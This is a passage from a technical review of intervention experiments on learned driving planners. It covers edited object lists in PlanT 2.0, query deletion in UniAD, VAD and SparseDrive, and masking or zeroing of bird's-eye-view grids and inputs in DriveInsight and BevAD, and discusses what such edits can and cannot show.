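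When the ego vehicle starts at a moderate distance from the site, PlanT 2.0 plans a path that goes around it correctly. When the vehicle starts closer, it would need to steer more sharply or stop, but PlanT 2.0 plans a lane change that is too gradual, and the path hits the site. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, this happens because the network memorised the shape of PDM-Lite's lane changes, which hardly vary and are needed in few training scenarios.

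**The ego vehicle's rotation.** In these scenes, an obstacle blocks the lane and oncoming traffic prevents the ego vehicle from going around it. In all four scenarios tested, the predicted speed jumped to that of normal driving once the ego vehicle was turned on the spot by about 10 to 15 degrees. The planner should still have waited, because turning the vehicle doesn't clear the road.

Gerstenecker and colleagues trace this to the expert, which starts to pull out only when the road is clear. The dataset also contains only successful drives, so an ego vehicle already angled towards the other lane was a reliable sign that it was safe to go. Like the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example, the angle results from a decision the driver has already made. Gerstenecker and colleagues had left the ego vehicle's speed out of the input, but they could not leave out its angle, because every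 position in the list is relative to the ego vehicle.

For the same reason, this edit is less selective than removing a cone. Turning the ego vehicle by 15 degrees shifts a car that is 20 metres ahead about 5 metres sideways in the planner's coordinates, and also turns the route and the road drawing. The paper's explanation for the jump in speed is more likely than a reaction to an unfamiliar arrangement, which alone would not obviously make the planner speed up at a similar angle in four different scenes. Unfamiliarity could still explain part of the jump. Training already included examples with small random shifts and rotations of the ego vehicle, which weakened the effect but did not remove it.

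In another CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues edited one sample from this scenario, moving the ego vehicle closer to the car in steps. The predicted speed fell as the gap shrank to about 6 metres, but at shorter distances it rose back to 36 km/h.

The planner's correct response depends on whether the parked car is about to move. Passing a stationary parked car is normal, but if the car is pulling out, the ego vehicle should give way whenever it can still stop. PlanT 2.0 does neither consistently, since it slows for the car from further away and then drives on when the car is close.

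In a full drive this leads to a collision. The expert's recorded waypoints extend two seconds ahead, so even before the parked car moves, they already include the expert's braking. The row of parked cars in this scenario is unlike any other in CARLA, which lets the planner recognise it and brake early. But CARLA releases the parked car based on the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delays the release. The ego vehicle ends up closer to the still-parked car than it ever was in training, and the planner accelerates. The authors attribute this to the lack of variety in the scenario's timing and in the expert's behaviour.

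The last edit raises the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h while a pedestrian crosses the road. As the limit rises, the planned stopping point moves closer to the pedestrian. If the vehicle can stop in time, it should stop at the same safe distance from the pedestrian whatever the limit.

PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own speed, so it seems to use the speed limit as a substitute. A vehicle braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h, so a higher assumed speed leads to a longer predicted stopping distance. If the vehicle is actually moving slowly, following the plan may make it stop braking or even accelerate towards the pedestrian.

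This fault has more to do with what the planner receives and outputs than with variety in the data. The planner isn't given the vehicle's speed, so guessing it from the speed limit is reasonable. Gerstenecker and colleagues mainly blame the waypoints, which combine the decision to stop with assumptions about how quickly the vehicle can stop. They suggest adding a separate output for emergency braking or giving the planner the vehicle's speed, although including speed made the driving worse in early trials. It did not harm the original PlanT. *Supplementary Material for PlanT*, by Renz, Chitta and colleagues, reports that a small version scored 72.01 without the vehicle's speed and 72.28 with it.

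### From edited scenes to whole drives

These edits show that the failures exist, but not how common they are. Gerstenecker and colleagues illustrate most of them with two or three pictures. They measured the rotation effect in four scenes and the 6-metre effect in one. They also built the edits while investigating failures they had seen on the validation routes, so the scenes are not a representative sample of driving.

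The same group later tested some of the findings in closed loop. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change absent from CARLA's standard scenarios. The group ran seven learned planners on these routes and scored each planner by the harmonic mean of its driving score and its success rate (the share of routes it completed without a fault).

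Removing the cones but leaving the large warning sign reduced PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0. The score is a harmonic mean that is zero whenever the success rate is zero, so PlanT 2.0 went from completing every such route cleanly to completing none. It also made a full evasive manoeuvre around a construction site that did not block its lane, and another around a single mailbox on the centre line.

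This confirms that the mistakes in the edited scenes lead to bad driving and don't correct themselves a moment later. The sample is small, though. The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of scenario, about six pairs each, and removing the cones is only one variation within one kind.

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, a separate group, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), showed how to make such edits more systematic. They parked two cars on either side of a road and narrowed the gap between them in twelve steps. They measured each gap in the simulator and labelled it passable or blocked before scoring the planners. They recorded separately how often a planner attempted the gap and how often it got through without contact. These two rates distinguish a planner that correctly stops from one that pushes through, which the usual driving score can fail to do.

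Four of the twelve widths counted as blocked, and each planner drove each width three times. The widest blocked gap was 2.07 metres, which the 1.84-metre-wide vehicle could fit through, but with too little clearance for the gap to count as open. PlanT 2.0 got through it without contact every time. In its nine runs at the narrower widths, it stopped three times and hit the parked cars six times. TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser that also uses a camera and a laser scanner, stopped in all twelve of its runs at blocked gaps. SimLingo, a vision-language model with one front camera, made contact in all twelve. Receiving the true position of every car was evidently not enough to make PlanT 2.0 stop reliably. It still had the highest average driving score of the seven planners over all twelve widths, at 72.5, compared with 59.2 for the rule-based expert, which stopped at every blocked gap.

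Parked cars are familiar objects to PlanT 2.0, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain the collisions. Fail2Drive notes that obstacles in CARLA's training scenarios always leave a way past, which is a likelier cause.

A similar sweep inside PlanT 2.0's object list would take little compute, because each step only means changing some numbers and running the network once. An experimenter could slide the construction site across the road ten centimetres at a time in hundreds of scenes and find where the planner starts to swerve. The swerve would be the same everywhere if the planner never used sideways position, but would fade or stop at the wrong place if it used position inaccurately. The published pictures aren't enough to tell which is the case.

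### Do the findings carry over to planners with sensors?

Both versions of PlanT are privileged planners in their main experiments, and the original drives considerably worse when a detector supplies its list of objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues still argue that their conclusions probably apply to sensor-based planners in CARLA, because they trace most of the faults to the expert and the dataset. Several sensor-based planners, including TransFuser++ and SimLingo, do share that expert. But the edits can't establish that the faults come from the expert or the dataset, because they only show how the trained network responds. The researchers then looked for a feature of the training data that would explain those responses.

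Fail2Drive supports the argument in part. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from the construction site, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.15 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.74 to 56.12. TransFuser++ also had a shortcut, but a different one from PlanT 2.0, which ignores the sign and relies on the cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the site's pattern in laser scans, which SimLingo doesn't use. That is possible, but the two planners differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the laser scanner.

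The planners also differed in how they reacted to things they should ignore, such as roadworks outside their lane or crowds on the pavement. On routes with these distractions, PlanT 2.0's score fell by 13.7%, SimLingo's by 5.9% and TransFuser++'s by 2.2%, while that of HiP-AD, which uses six cameras, improved by 4.1%. Swerving for harmless objects is therefore a much bigger problem for PlanT 2.0 than for the others. Editing PlanT 2.0's object list is a good way to find faults worth testing for in a sensor-based planner, but it doesn't predict which of those faults the sensor-based planner will have.

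### Is the training data to blame?

The direct test would be to train PlanT 2.0 on construction sites in varied positions and then repeat the edits. Training takes about six hours on two graphics cards, so most of the work would be building the scenarios and an expert that can drive through them. Gerstenecker and colleagues leave this to future research.

The closest experiment changed the expert for a different planner, TransFuser++. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) modified the expert, PDM-Lite, so that it no longer reacted to road users outside the learner's camera view and braked more cautiously near hazards. Training TransFuser++ on a dataset of the same size and coverage from the modified expert raised its driving score on medium-length routes from 22.51 to 34.05, although the new expert drove no better than the old one. This is good evidence that the way an expert drives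 can cause faults in the planner that imitates it. However, the changes mostly addressed the gap between the information available to the expert and what sensors can show, which is not PlanT 2.0's problem, and the experiment did not add new kinds of obstacle.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) comes closer to testing the complaint that the data contain only successful drives. It continued training a sensor-based planner on situations that arose from the planner's own driving, including the moments before an expert had to take over. The planner's success rate on Fail2Drive's altered routes was 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. It also slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, where SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed, even though CARLA's standard scenarios contain no fully blocked roads. If that result holds up, some of these failures could be fixed without adding every missing type of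 obstacle to the data.

The data are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. After Nguyen and colleagues improved the expert, the planner still steered aggressively towards its next navigation point and ignored hazards on the way. They attributed this to the network's design. Removing one small component that gave the navigation point too much influence raised the score again, from 34.05 to 40.70, with no change to the training data. PlanT 2.0 is also sensitive to its design. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained two versions with the same expert and tested them on CARLA's validation routes. The version that output only waypoints spaced in time got a normalised score of 8.1, while the version that also output a separate path for steering got 28.6.

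## Whether deleting an object query removes the object: UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive

PlanT 2.0 gets its information about a traffic cone from one row in a list. Planners that start from camera images instead compute their object queries partway through the network, and the same images also feed other vectors, some of which reach the plan. Deleting a car's query keeps information about the car from reaching the plan only if no other vector carries it there. Whether one does depends on the planner's architecture and on where in the network the experimenter deletes the query.

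### How a car reaches UniAD's plan

UniAD turns its camera images into a BEV grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre across. A tracking module fills object queries from the grid, and one extra query in the same set stands for the ego vehicle. A motion module then forecasts the paths of all road users, including the ego vehicle, and passes its ego query to the planner, which outputs six waypoints. In the design that Hu and colleagues describe, information about a car ahead can affect the plan in five ways:

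- In the tracking module, the ego query attends to the grid and to the other queries, including the car's.
- In the motion module, the ego query attends to the car's query again, and to other road users' queries that may already contain information about the car.
- The motion module also samples the grid around the endpoint of each predicted path. If the ego vehicle's predicted endpoint is near the car, the samples include the car's cells.
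- The planner attends to the whole grid, in three successive layers.
- After planning, a correction step pushes the waypoints away from cells that UniAD expects other road users to occupy.

If an experimenter deletes the car's query as it leaves the tracking module, the ego query can no longer attend to it in the motion module. But the grid is unchanged, and the ego query keeps anything it picked up about the car during tracking. Deleting the query earlier doesn't solve the problem, because UniAD starts with 900 queries and another may detect the car instead.

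The deletion does disable the correction step for that car. UniAD predicts a separate occupancy map for each road user by combining that road user's features with the grid, and then merges the maps. A car without a query gets no map, so its cells count as free. The correction replaces the planned waypoints $\hat\tau$ with

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau}\ \lVert \tau - \hat{\tau} \rVert_2 + 5\sum_{t}\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\lVert \tau_t - (x,y)\rVert^2/2}$$

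where the inner sum covers the occupied cells within a distance of 5 from waypoint $\tau_t$. If the distances are in metres, an occupied cell three metres from a waypoint adds about a fiftieth as much to the penalty as one a metre away. The correction therefore does almost nothing until the plan passes close to the car.

This makes some plan changes misleading. If the learned planner ignores a lead car and only the correction keeps the waypoints away from it, deleting the car's query moves the final plan a lot even though the learned planner doesn't use the query. Recording the waypoints before and after the correction would reveal this. Deletion can also be incomplete. The features behind each occupancy map combine the track query with the car's position and its motion query, so zeroing only the track query leaves the other two in place.

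Hu and colleagues tested the correction on nuScenes. It runs only after training, so switching it off requires no retraining. Without it, the collision rate rose from 0.13% to 0.30% at one second ahead and from 1.05% to 1.39% at three seconds. But the plan's distance from the recorded path at one second fell from 0.54 to 0.44 metres.

The UniAD paper also compares versions with and without the planner's attention to the grid, neither of which used the correction or a collision penalty in training. Removing the attention raised the one-second collision rate from 0.35% to 0.56%, but the three-second rate only from 1.58% to 1.64%. Because the two versions were trained separately, the one without the attention could have learned to get more from the ego query. The small difference at three seconds therefore does not mean that the finished UniAD makes little use of the grid.

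All of these rates come from a rough collision test. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compared UniAD's planner with a rule-based one on the same recordings. The rule-based planner collided more often on UniAD's own test (0.75% against UniAD's 0.28%) but less often on a stricter test that uses the vehicle's true outline (0.14% against 0.53%).

### A deleted lead car and an unchanged plan

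Suppose UniAD is following a car and plans to slow by 6 m/s, stopping far enough back that the correction doesn't change the plan. The experimenter deletes the car's query after tracking, and UniAD still plans to slow by 6 m/s. At least three kinds of planner would give this result. The table shows how much each would plan to slow, in m/s, after different interventions.

| How the planner works | Nothing deleted | Query deleted | Grid cells blanked | Both |
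|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the car's query or its grid cells, whichever is available | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Uses only the car's grid cells | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Slows for another reason, such as a red light | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Reliance measured by deleting the query is zero in every row, even though two of these planners slow only because of the car. The experimenter has to remove both the query and the car's grid cells to distinguish these two from the planner that slows for a red light. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide covers about 33 of UniAD's 40,000 cells. They would have to blank those cells after the tracking module has used them, since blanking them earlier would probably stop the tracker from finding the car.

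Even when deleting the query changes the plan, the planner's total reliance on the car could be smaller than that change. The query and the grid could push the plan in opposite directions, and deleting one of them would then move the plan more than removing the car altogether.

The supplement to the UniAD paper shows two consecutive frames of a scene in which the tracker itself leaves out the queries for two cars. It misses a fast car approaching an intersection in the first frame and a stationary car in both. The planner still attends strongly to the grid at both cars' positions. Hu and colleagues present this as a strength, because the planner may be able to react to a car that the tracker missed. It also means that the planner uses information from the grid that bypasses the queries. How much this information changes the plan is unclear, because a large attention weight does not guarantee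 a large effect and this is a single scene chosen for illustration.

An unchanged plan could also mean that the planner ignores the car. Look's main experiment suggests that UniAD's planner sometimes does. It used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and tested sixteen rule-based planners in place of UniAD's own. These planners used UniAD's detected objects, forecasts, occupancy predictions and road masks. In one scene, a car stands 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner keeps driving and hits it after four seconds, while the best rule-based planner goes around it. Deleting the car's query in such a scene might change UniAD's plan very little, because the plan barely responds to the car even when the query is present.

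Over 436 scenarios, the best replacement raised the simulator's driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, and nine of the sixteen replacements scored higher than UniAD's planner. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those scenarios the best replacement completed the route, and in another 131 it hit a car too. Look attributes the 31 crashes to the planner and not to the perception. That is likely for many of them, but although both planners used the same perception network, the cameras recorded different images once the planners chose different paths, and the replacement may have had a better view of the car. Checking whether UniAD had detected the car before each of its crashes would settle this.

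The rule-based planners also don't read the bird's-eye-view feature grid, so removing a car from the detections, the forecasts and the predicted occupancy removes it from everything they receive about other road users. Running the same deletions on UniAD's planner and on one of these replacements would show how a complete deletion affects planning on the same detections.

### VAD: no direct view of the grid

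VAD's ego query doesn't attend to the BEV grid. In Tang and colleagues' causal graph of VAD, the object and map queries feed a set of vectors describing how road users will move, and the ego query draws on those vectors and on the map queries. Because the ego query has no direct access to the car's grid cells, an unchanged plan after the car's query is deleted is better evidence in VAD than in UniAD that the car did not matter.

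Other queries can still contain information about the car. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), which compares planners that receive true object positions with planners that detect objects, describes its version of VAD, in which road users' vectors attend to each other and to the map before the ego query attends to them. A cyclist's vector may therefore contain information about the parked car the cyclist is about to pass. Deleting the car before this exchange does not fully solve the problem, because the detector has already mixed some information between queries. Map queries can also contain traces of the car from the shared grid, for example a query for a lane line that the car partly hides.

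Some of the remaining evidence, such as the cyclist's visible swerve, should stay because it is a fact about the cyclist. Information that attention copied from the car's query into the cyclist's query is an artefact of the network. It is impossible to tell from the plan alone which of the two the planner used.

Tang and colleagues try to reduce this kind of mixing by changing the training. They collect queries from a trained VAD, cluster them into typical contexts, and add modules that estimate the part of each query that is predictable from these contexts and subtract it before the next stage uses the query. They report that the resulting planner, CausalVAD, performs better in noisy scenes designed to provoke causal confusion. The subtraction targets associations that recur across the dataset. It isn't designed to remove information about one particular car from its neighbour's query, so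 deletion experiments on CausalVAD would have much the same leakage.

Duplicate detections are a bigger concern in VAD than in UniAD. UniAD passes on new detections only if their confidence is at least 0.4. In the version of VAD that *Bench2Drive-Plan* describes, the ego query attends to every query, regardless of detection confidence. If a strong query and a weak one both represent the lead car, masking the strong one leaves the weak one in place and gives it more attention weight.

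*Bench2Drive-Plan* also tested a version in which the ego query attends only to queries with a confidence of at least 0.5, which amounts to deleting all the others. In closed-loop driving in CARLA, this filter raised the driving score from 47.48 to 50.53, and from 51.42 to 56.38 in a version that gave the planning error more weight in training. Low-confidence queries evidently influence VAD's driving, on balance for the worse, but the test doesn't show whether the effect comes from duplicates or from background. The filter also appears to have been in place during training, in which case the scores compare different networks. Both gains are smaller than the difference between two versions of VAD, which scored 38.65 and 44.31 on the same routes.

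When another test in the paper replaced everything VAD detects with encodings of the true scene, the driving score rose only from 44.31 to 48.76. PLUTO, a privileged planner, dropped from 64.74 to 61.37 when it received queries from VAD's perception instead of the true scene. Faulty detections therefore account for only a modest part of VAD's poor driving, and the way it uses its queries seems to matter more. The version of VAD with true inputs would also be a good comparison for deletion experiments, because it has no camera-based grid in which traces of a deleted car could remain. However, it was trained separately, so its reliance on any given car may differ from VAD's.

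### SparseDrive: a path from the front camera

SparseDrive has no BEV grid, so its object queries might seem to be the only way a car can reach the plan. But the vector for the ego vehicle starts as an average of the front camera's features:

$$F_e = \text{AveragePool}(I_{\text{front}})$$

SparseDrive fills the vector for any other road user from the parts of the images that show it. The ego vehicle's cameras do not see the ego vehicle, so Sun and colleagues start its vector from an average over the whole image instead. This bypass path is deliberate, because they also wanted the plan to take account of obstacles that the detector cannot recognise. It probably carries less information than UniAD's, since averaging discards most of the information about where things are. A lead car that fills much of the view should affect the average more than a distant pedestrian does. To test this path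 separately, an experimenter could replace the ego vehicle's starting vector with one from a similar frame in which the road is empty.

SparseDrive's planner receives each object's box as well as its feature vector. Zeroing the feature vector, as Guo and colleagues did, does not by itself remove the box. To remove the object, the experimenter has to clear the box too, or instead mask the whole object wherever the planner attends to it.

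The planner also has a memory that stores vectors from a fixed number of earlier frames for each detected object and the ego vehicle. Each vector attends to its own history before attending to other objects. If the experimenter zeroes the car's current vector but leaves its history, attention can restore part of the lost information. The ego vehicle's history is another route for information about the car to reach the planner, because its stored vectors come from frames with the car in view. SparseDrive also sets the ego vehicle's starting velocity to its own estimate from the previous frame, so any slowing the car has already caused remains in the input.

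SparseDrive's last planning step makes the size of a plan change hard to interpret. SparseDrive proposes several paths, each with a score, sets the score to zero for any path that would collide with another road user's forecast path, and chooses the path with the highest remaining score. If the experimenter deletes a car before the forecast, this check no longer covers that car. SparseDrive can then choose a path that the check had ruled out, and the plan may jump by several metres although the learned scores hardly changed. The deletion may also change the scores considerably without changing which path ranks first, in which case measured reliance would be zero. Recording every path's score before and after the collision check would show both effects.

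### PARA-Drive and planning without object queries

PARA-Drive, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the extreme case. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its architecture as fully parallel. In such a design, detection and planning use the same features, but neither feeds the other. Deleting a car's query changes the list of detected objects but can't change the plan, so every object would have a reliance of zero even if the planner responded perfectly to all of them.

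The two tasks still affect each other during training, because both adjust the shared features. Learning to detect cars may well make those features more useful for planning. Measuring that contribution would require retraining the planner without the detection task, because intervening on the queries of a trained model cannot reveal it.

Planners without a path from object queries to the plan can score about as well as planners with one. In results collected in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, PARA-Drive, which has no such path, scored 84.0 on NAVSIM, compared with 83.4 for UniAD. NAVSIM is based on real recordings, and other road users do not react to the ego vehicle. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (Li et al., 2024) includes an even simpler baseline, which has no detection or forecasting module and lets its ego query attend directly to the BEV grid.

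Hu and colleagues trained comparable versions of UniAD on nuScenes. The table gives the average distance from the recorded path and the average collision rate.

| Version of UniAD | Distance (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads for all tasks | 1.154 | 0.941 |
| Planning only | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| Planning with tracking, mapping and motion forecasts | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All modules, including occupancy | 1.004 | 0.430 |

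The full system was best on both measures, but a planner with no detected objects came within 13 centimetres of it on distance. Most of the fall in collisions came with the occupancy module, which the correction step depends on. The object queries may therefore affect UniAD's collision rate more through that final correction than through the learned planner's use of them. The table can't establish this, because each version is a different network, and one trained without object queries must learn to plan another way. The full system, once trained, could still depend heavily on its object queries even though it could have learned to plan without them.

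### Deletion over several frames

The planners also carry information from one frame to the next. UniAD and VAD use earlier frames to build the current grid, so the grid may still contain information about a car that has just passed behind a lorry. UniAD also carries its track queries forward. If an experimenter deletes a car's track query in only one frame, a new detection query can pick up the car again in the next, because the car is still in the grid.

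Track queries can also remain after their objects are no longer visible. Hu and colleagues keep a track query until its confidence has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds (four frames at nuScenes's two labelled frames per second), so that UniAD doesn't lose a car that is briefly hidden. Painting the car out of the camera images may therefore leave its query in UniAD for up to two seconds, while deleting the query leaves the car in the grid. So altering a single frame is a poor test of what UniAD would do without the car. The experimenter has to repeat the edit on every frame, ideally starting before the car first appears, so that neither the grid nor the stored queries contain older information about it.

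## Masking bird's-eye-view features and map elements

To remove a car completely from UniAD, an experimenter has to delete the car's query and mask part of the bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid. In PARA-Drive, the grid is the only internal representation where deleting a car can affect the plan.

### Why a grid cell is harder to delete than a token

In UniAD's grid, a car covers about nine by four cells, but information about it can spread well beyond them. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes DriveInsight, a planner from the Chinese technology company Baidu. For every pixel, DriveInsight's network estimates the probability of each depth and distributes the pixel's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. If 20 and 25 metres are both likely depths for a car, some of its features end up in the cells at each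 distance. Convolutional layers then mix each cell's features with those of its neighbours. Three layers that each reach one cell further in every direction would spread information from a nine-by-four block (36 cells) to a 15-by-10 block (150 cells).

In UniAD and VAD, each bird's-eye-view cell samples the camera images at several learned positions and uses the grid from the previous frame. DriveInsight merges the current grid with stored grids from earlier frames. Masking a car's cells before that merge leaves the car's features in the stored grids, while masking them afterwards leaves any information about the car that neighbouring cells have picked up.

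The grid can also hold information that isn't about the surroundings. VAD's encoder mixes the ego vehicle's motion into the grid, and *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the root cause of the planner's over-reliance on that motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues) compared separately trained versions of VAD on nuScenes. Adding ego status only to the grid cut the average distance from the recorded path from 1.25 metres to 0.72. Blanking VAD's whole grid would therefore remove motion information along with the scene, and the plan could change for either reason.

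The experimenter also has to choose what to put in the masked cells. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) writes the operation as

$$F^{\text{mask}} = (1-M)\odot F + M\odot m$$

where $F$ is the grid, $M$ is 1 in the masked cells and 0 elsewhere, and $m$ is the replacement value. As with tokens, the meaning of a zero depends on where in the network the experimenter writes it. In a design like DriveInsight's, a cell that receives no pixel and no laser point would normally start at zero, so zero first stands for a place the sensors can't see, such as the road behind a lorry. Later layers change those values, and by the time the grid reaches the planner, a zero vector may be unlike anything in the training data. Neither case is the same as a stretch of road that the cameras saw to be empty. A cautious planner might well slow down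 for an unseen area and not for an empty one, so features copied from nearby empty road would be a better replacement.

The pretraining paper uses a learned vector for $m$ and masks the cells around a possible future path of the ego vehicle while the network learns to predict the risk there. It warns that masking removes the selected vectors but not information the network encoded earlier.

### DriveInsight: zeroing one input at a time

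The Baidu researchers built DriveInsight to measure how much each of a planner's inputs contributes to its driving in CARLA. Its BEV grid comes from four cameras and a laser scanner. Alongside the grid, the planner receives structured inputs directly from the simulator:

- its current and past speeds
- a map made of lines, a list of obstacles, the traffic lights and the stop signs
- a navigation command such as "left", a target point that can be hundreds of metres from the next one, and a lane-level route with a point every metre

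An ego query attends to all the inputs and produces the waypoints. The researchers set one input at a time to zero and measured how well the planner drove.

| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26 | 0.96 |
| BEV features | 51.66 | 80.82 | 0.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60 | 0.68 |
| Route | 20.64 | 29.03 | 0.64 |
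| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47 | 0.69 |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36 | 0.93 |
| Past speeds | 93.92 | 99.59 | 0.94 |
| Map | 94.55 | 99.78 | 0.94 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 | 98.43 | 0.95 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25 | 0.95 |
| Navigation command | 96.61 | 99.11 | 0.97 |

The paper does not explicitly state whether the planner was retrained for each row. The phrase "setting each component to zero" suggests that the researchers changed the inputs to a single trained planner, and the scores are consistent with this. A planner retrained without the dense route would still have the target point, and other CARLA planners drive with target points as their only route input, so it should have learned to complete much more than 29% of the route.

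The baseline matches DriveInsight's result on Town05 Short, a set of 32 routes of 70 metres each. Deleting the map lowered the score by 0.75 points and deleting the obstacle list lowered it by 0.44, while deleting the navigation command raised it by 1.31. With so few routes, none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. CARLA multiplies a route's score by 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle, so on a single pass, one extra collision on an otherwise perfect route lowers the average by 1.25 points.

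### Are the map and the obstacle list unimportant?

The scores show that the planner can drive these routes without the obstacle list when it has the BEV features. They don't support the paper's conclusion that the map, command, stop signs and obstacles are insignificant for planning. DriveInsight's cameras and laser scanner also record the road and the other vehicles, so much of the information in the map and the obstacle list remains in the BEV features when either one is deleted. Similarly, removing one of the two cars at the T-junction leaves the other to wait for.

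The paper's gradient analysis, which measures how strongly the waypoints respond to small changes in an input, also suggests that the inputs matter. The waypoints became more sensitive to the obstacle list when an obstacle appeared ahead, and more sensitive to the map in turns. The plan can depend on an input even if deleting it leaves the driving score unchanged, because a slightly different plan may still avoid every collision.

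Zeroing the obstacle list and the BEV features together would show whether the list is redundant or irrelevant. If the score fell much below 51.66, that would mean the planner had been using the list as a substitute for the BEV features.

Some evidence suggests that a map matters a great deal when a planner has no other information about the road. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested DrivoR, a planner that reads 64 vectors summarising its camera images, on NAVSIM. It scored 72.9 with ego status alone, 86.6 with ego status and a detailed map, and 93.7 with ego status and cameras, so adding the map recovered about two thirds of what the cameras added. They built and trained a map encoder for the map version, so the test measures how much a map can contribute, not how much a finished planner uses one.

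The BEV result also needs careful interpretation. PlanT drives well from a list of vehicles and a route, without sensor features, so DriveInsight's structured inputs probably contain enough information to score far above 51.66. But DriveInsight was trained with a BEV grid present, so training put little pressure on it to learn to drive without one.

Traffic lights had no such substitute, although they appear in the camera images. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that road geometry and other road users dominate the features learned from images and overshadow small, sparse things like lights and signs. Training VAD to locate lights and signs as an extra task reduced the distance between its planned path and the recorded one on nuScenes from 0.72 to 0.63 metres. In DriveInsight the simulator also supplied the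 lights' state directly, so training put even less pressure on the model to extract it from the images.

### What training with missing inputs does to the result

The Baidu researchers randomly masked some of DriveInsight's inputs during training to discourage shortcuts. A zeroed input is therefore less likely to disrupt the planner just because it is unfamiliar. But the planner also learns to work without some inputs, so zeroing them may show less reliance than it would in a planner trained with every input present. The paper does not list which inputs were masked or how often. A fall to 20.64 without the route would be surprising if the route had often been masked in training.

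*NavMapFusion* (2025) shows how much this training can matter, though its network doesn't plan; it builds a detailed road map from sensor data and a coarse navigation map. The paper tested the finished network with lines randomly dropped from the navigation map. When more than 70% of the lines were dropped, the network did worse than with no navigation map at all, so the few remaining lines evidently made its output worse. Dropping lines during training as well made the decline more gradual, and a drop rate of 10% in training worked best across the whole range of test drop rates.

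*Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for caution, using a planner built on a language model. When the model's unchanged final planner received the plan-carrying vector from an early layer, it produced poor paths. Newly trained readouts recovered much of the lost accuracy from the same vector. A planner's failure on an altered representation can therefore mean that the information is present in a form the planner can't use, rather than missing.

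### Editing lights, speed and the route

The Baidu researchers also changed inputs to false values, which avoids having to interpret what a zero means. They describe the outcomes but give no counts. When they changed a green light to red in the structured input, the ego vehicle slowed and braked before the stop line. The camera images still showed green, so the planner followed the simulator's label over its cameras.

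Fixing DriveInsight's speed input at zero made the planned waypoints bunch together, and the vehicle crept forward as if starting from rest. Fixing it at 10 m/s spread the waypoints out and made the vehicle accelerate, but the vehicle still avoided obstacles. Adding noise to the map or randomly masking parts of it did not significantly increase how often the vehicle drove off the road or got stuck.

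The route edits are harder to reconcile with the zeroing results. Changing only the route or only the target point had little effect on where the vehicle went. When the researchers changed both together, the vehicle followed them, even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road. With a true target point, zeroing the route did more harm than falsifying it, since the planner roughly kept its course with a false route but completed only 29% of the distance with a zeroed one.

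The zeros themselves may have caused some of the damage. If the researchers zeroed the coordinates, and the coordinates are relative to the ego vehicle, every point on the route lay at the vehicle's own position, as though it had already arrived. That could explain why the planner stopped early, although an infraction score of 0.64 means that it also committed infractions. The edits may have been too small to pull the vehicle off course, and the paper's description does not rule this out.

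### Masking part of the grid

When the Baidu researchers masked random parts of the BEV grid at test time, DriveInsight more often collided, ran red lights, entered wrong lanes, left the road and got stuck. The structured inputs, including the obstacle list and traffic-light states, were intact but did not make up for the missing parts of the grid. The researchers conclude that the grid provides information the planner needs to drive safely. That is plausible for the collisions, but the red-light violations are harder to explain because the planner still received the state of the lights. It may need the grid to judge where to stop, or an incomplete grid may disrupt its planning in general. Because the masks were random, the test also can't show which places or objects matter.

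Masking a chosen region had the opposite effect in BevAD, a CARLA planner based on PARA-Drive. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) stopped their planner from attending to the leftmost 20% and rightmost 20% of its 100 by 100 grid, leaving 6,000 of the 10,000 cells. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes, masking the trained planner raised its driving score from 66.86 to 71.79 and the share of routes it completed without a fault from 36.36% to 41.37%. Training with the mask from the start gave a driving score of 72.40, so masking the trained planner achieved almost all of the gain.

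The planner therefore used the outer cells, and on balance they made its driving worse. Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had memorised landmarks in the training towns and learned to act on them. In their examples, the planner attends strongly to isolated cells that are far away, hidden from the cameras or irrelevant.

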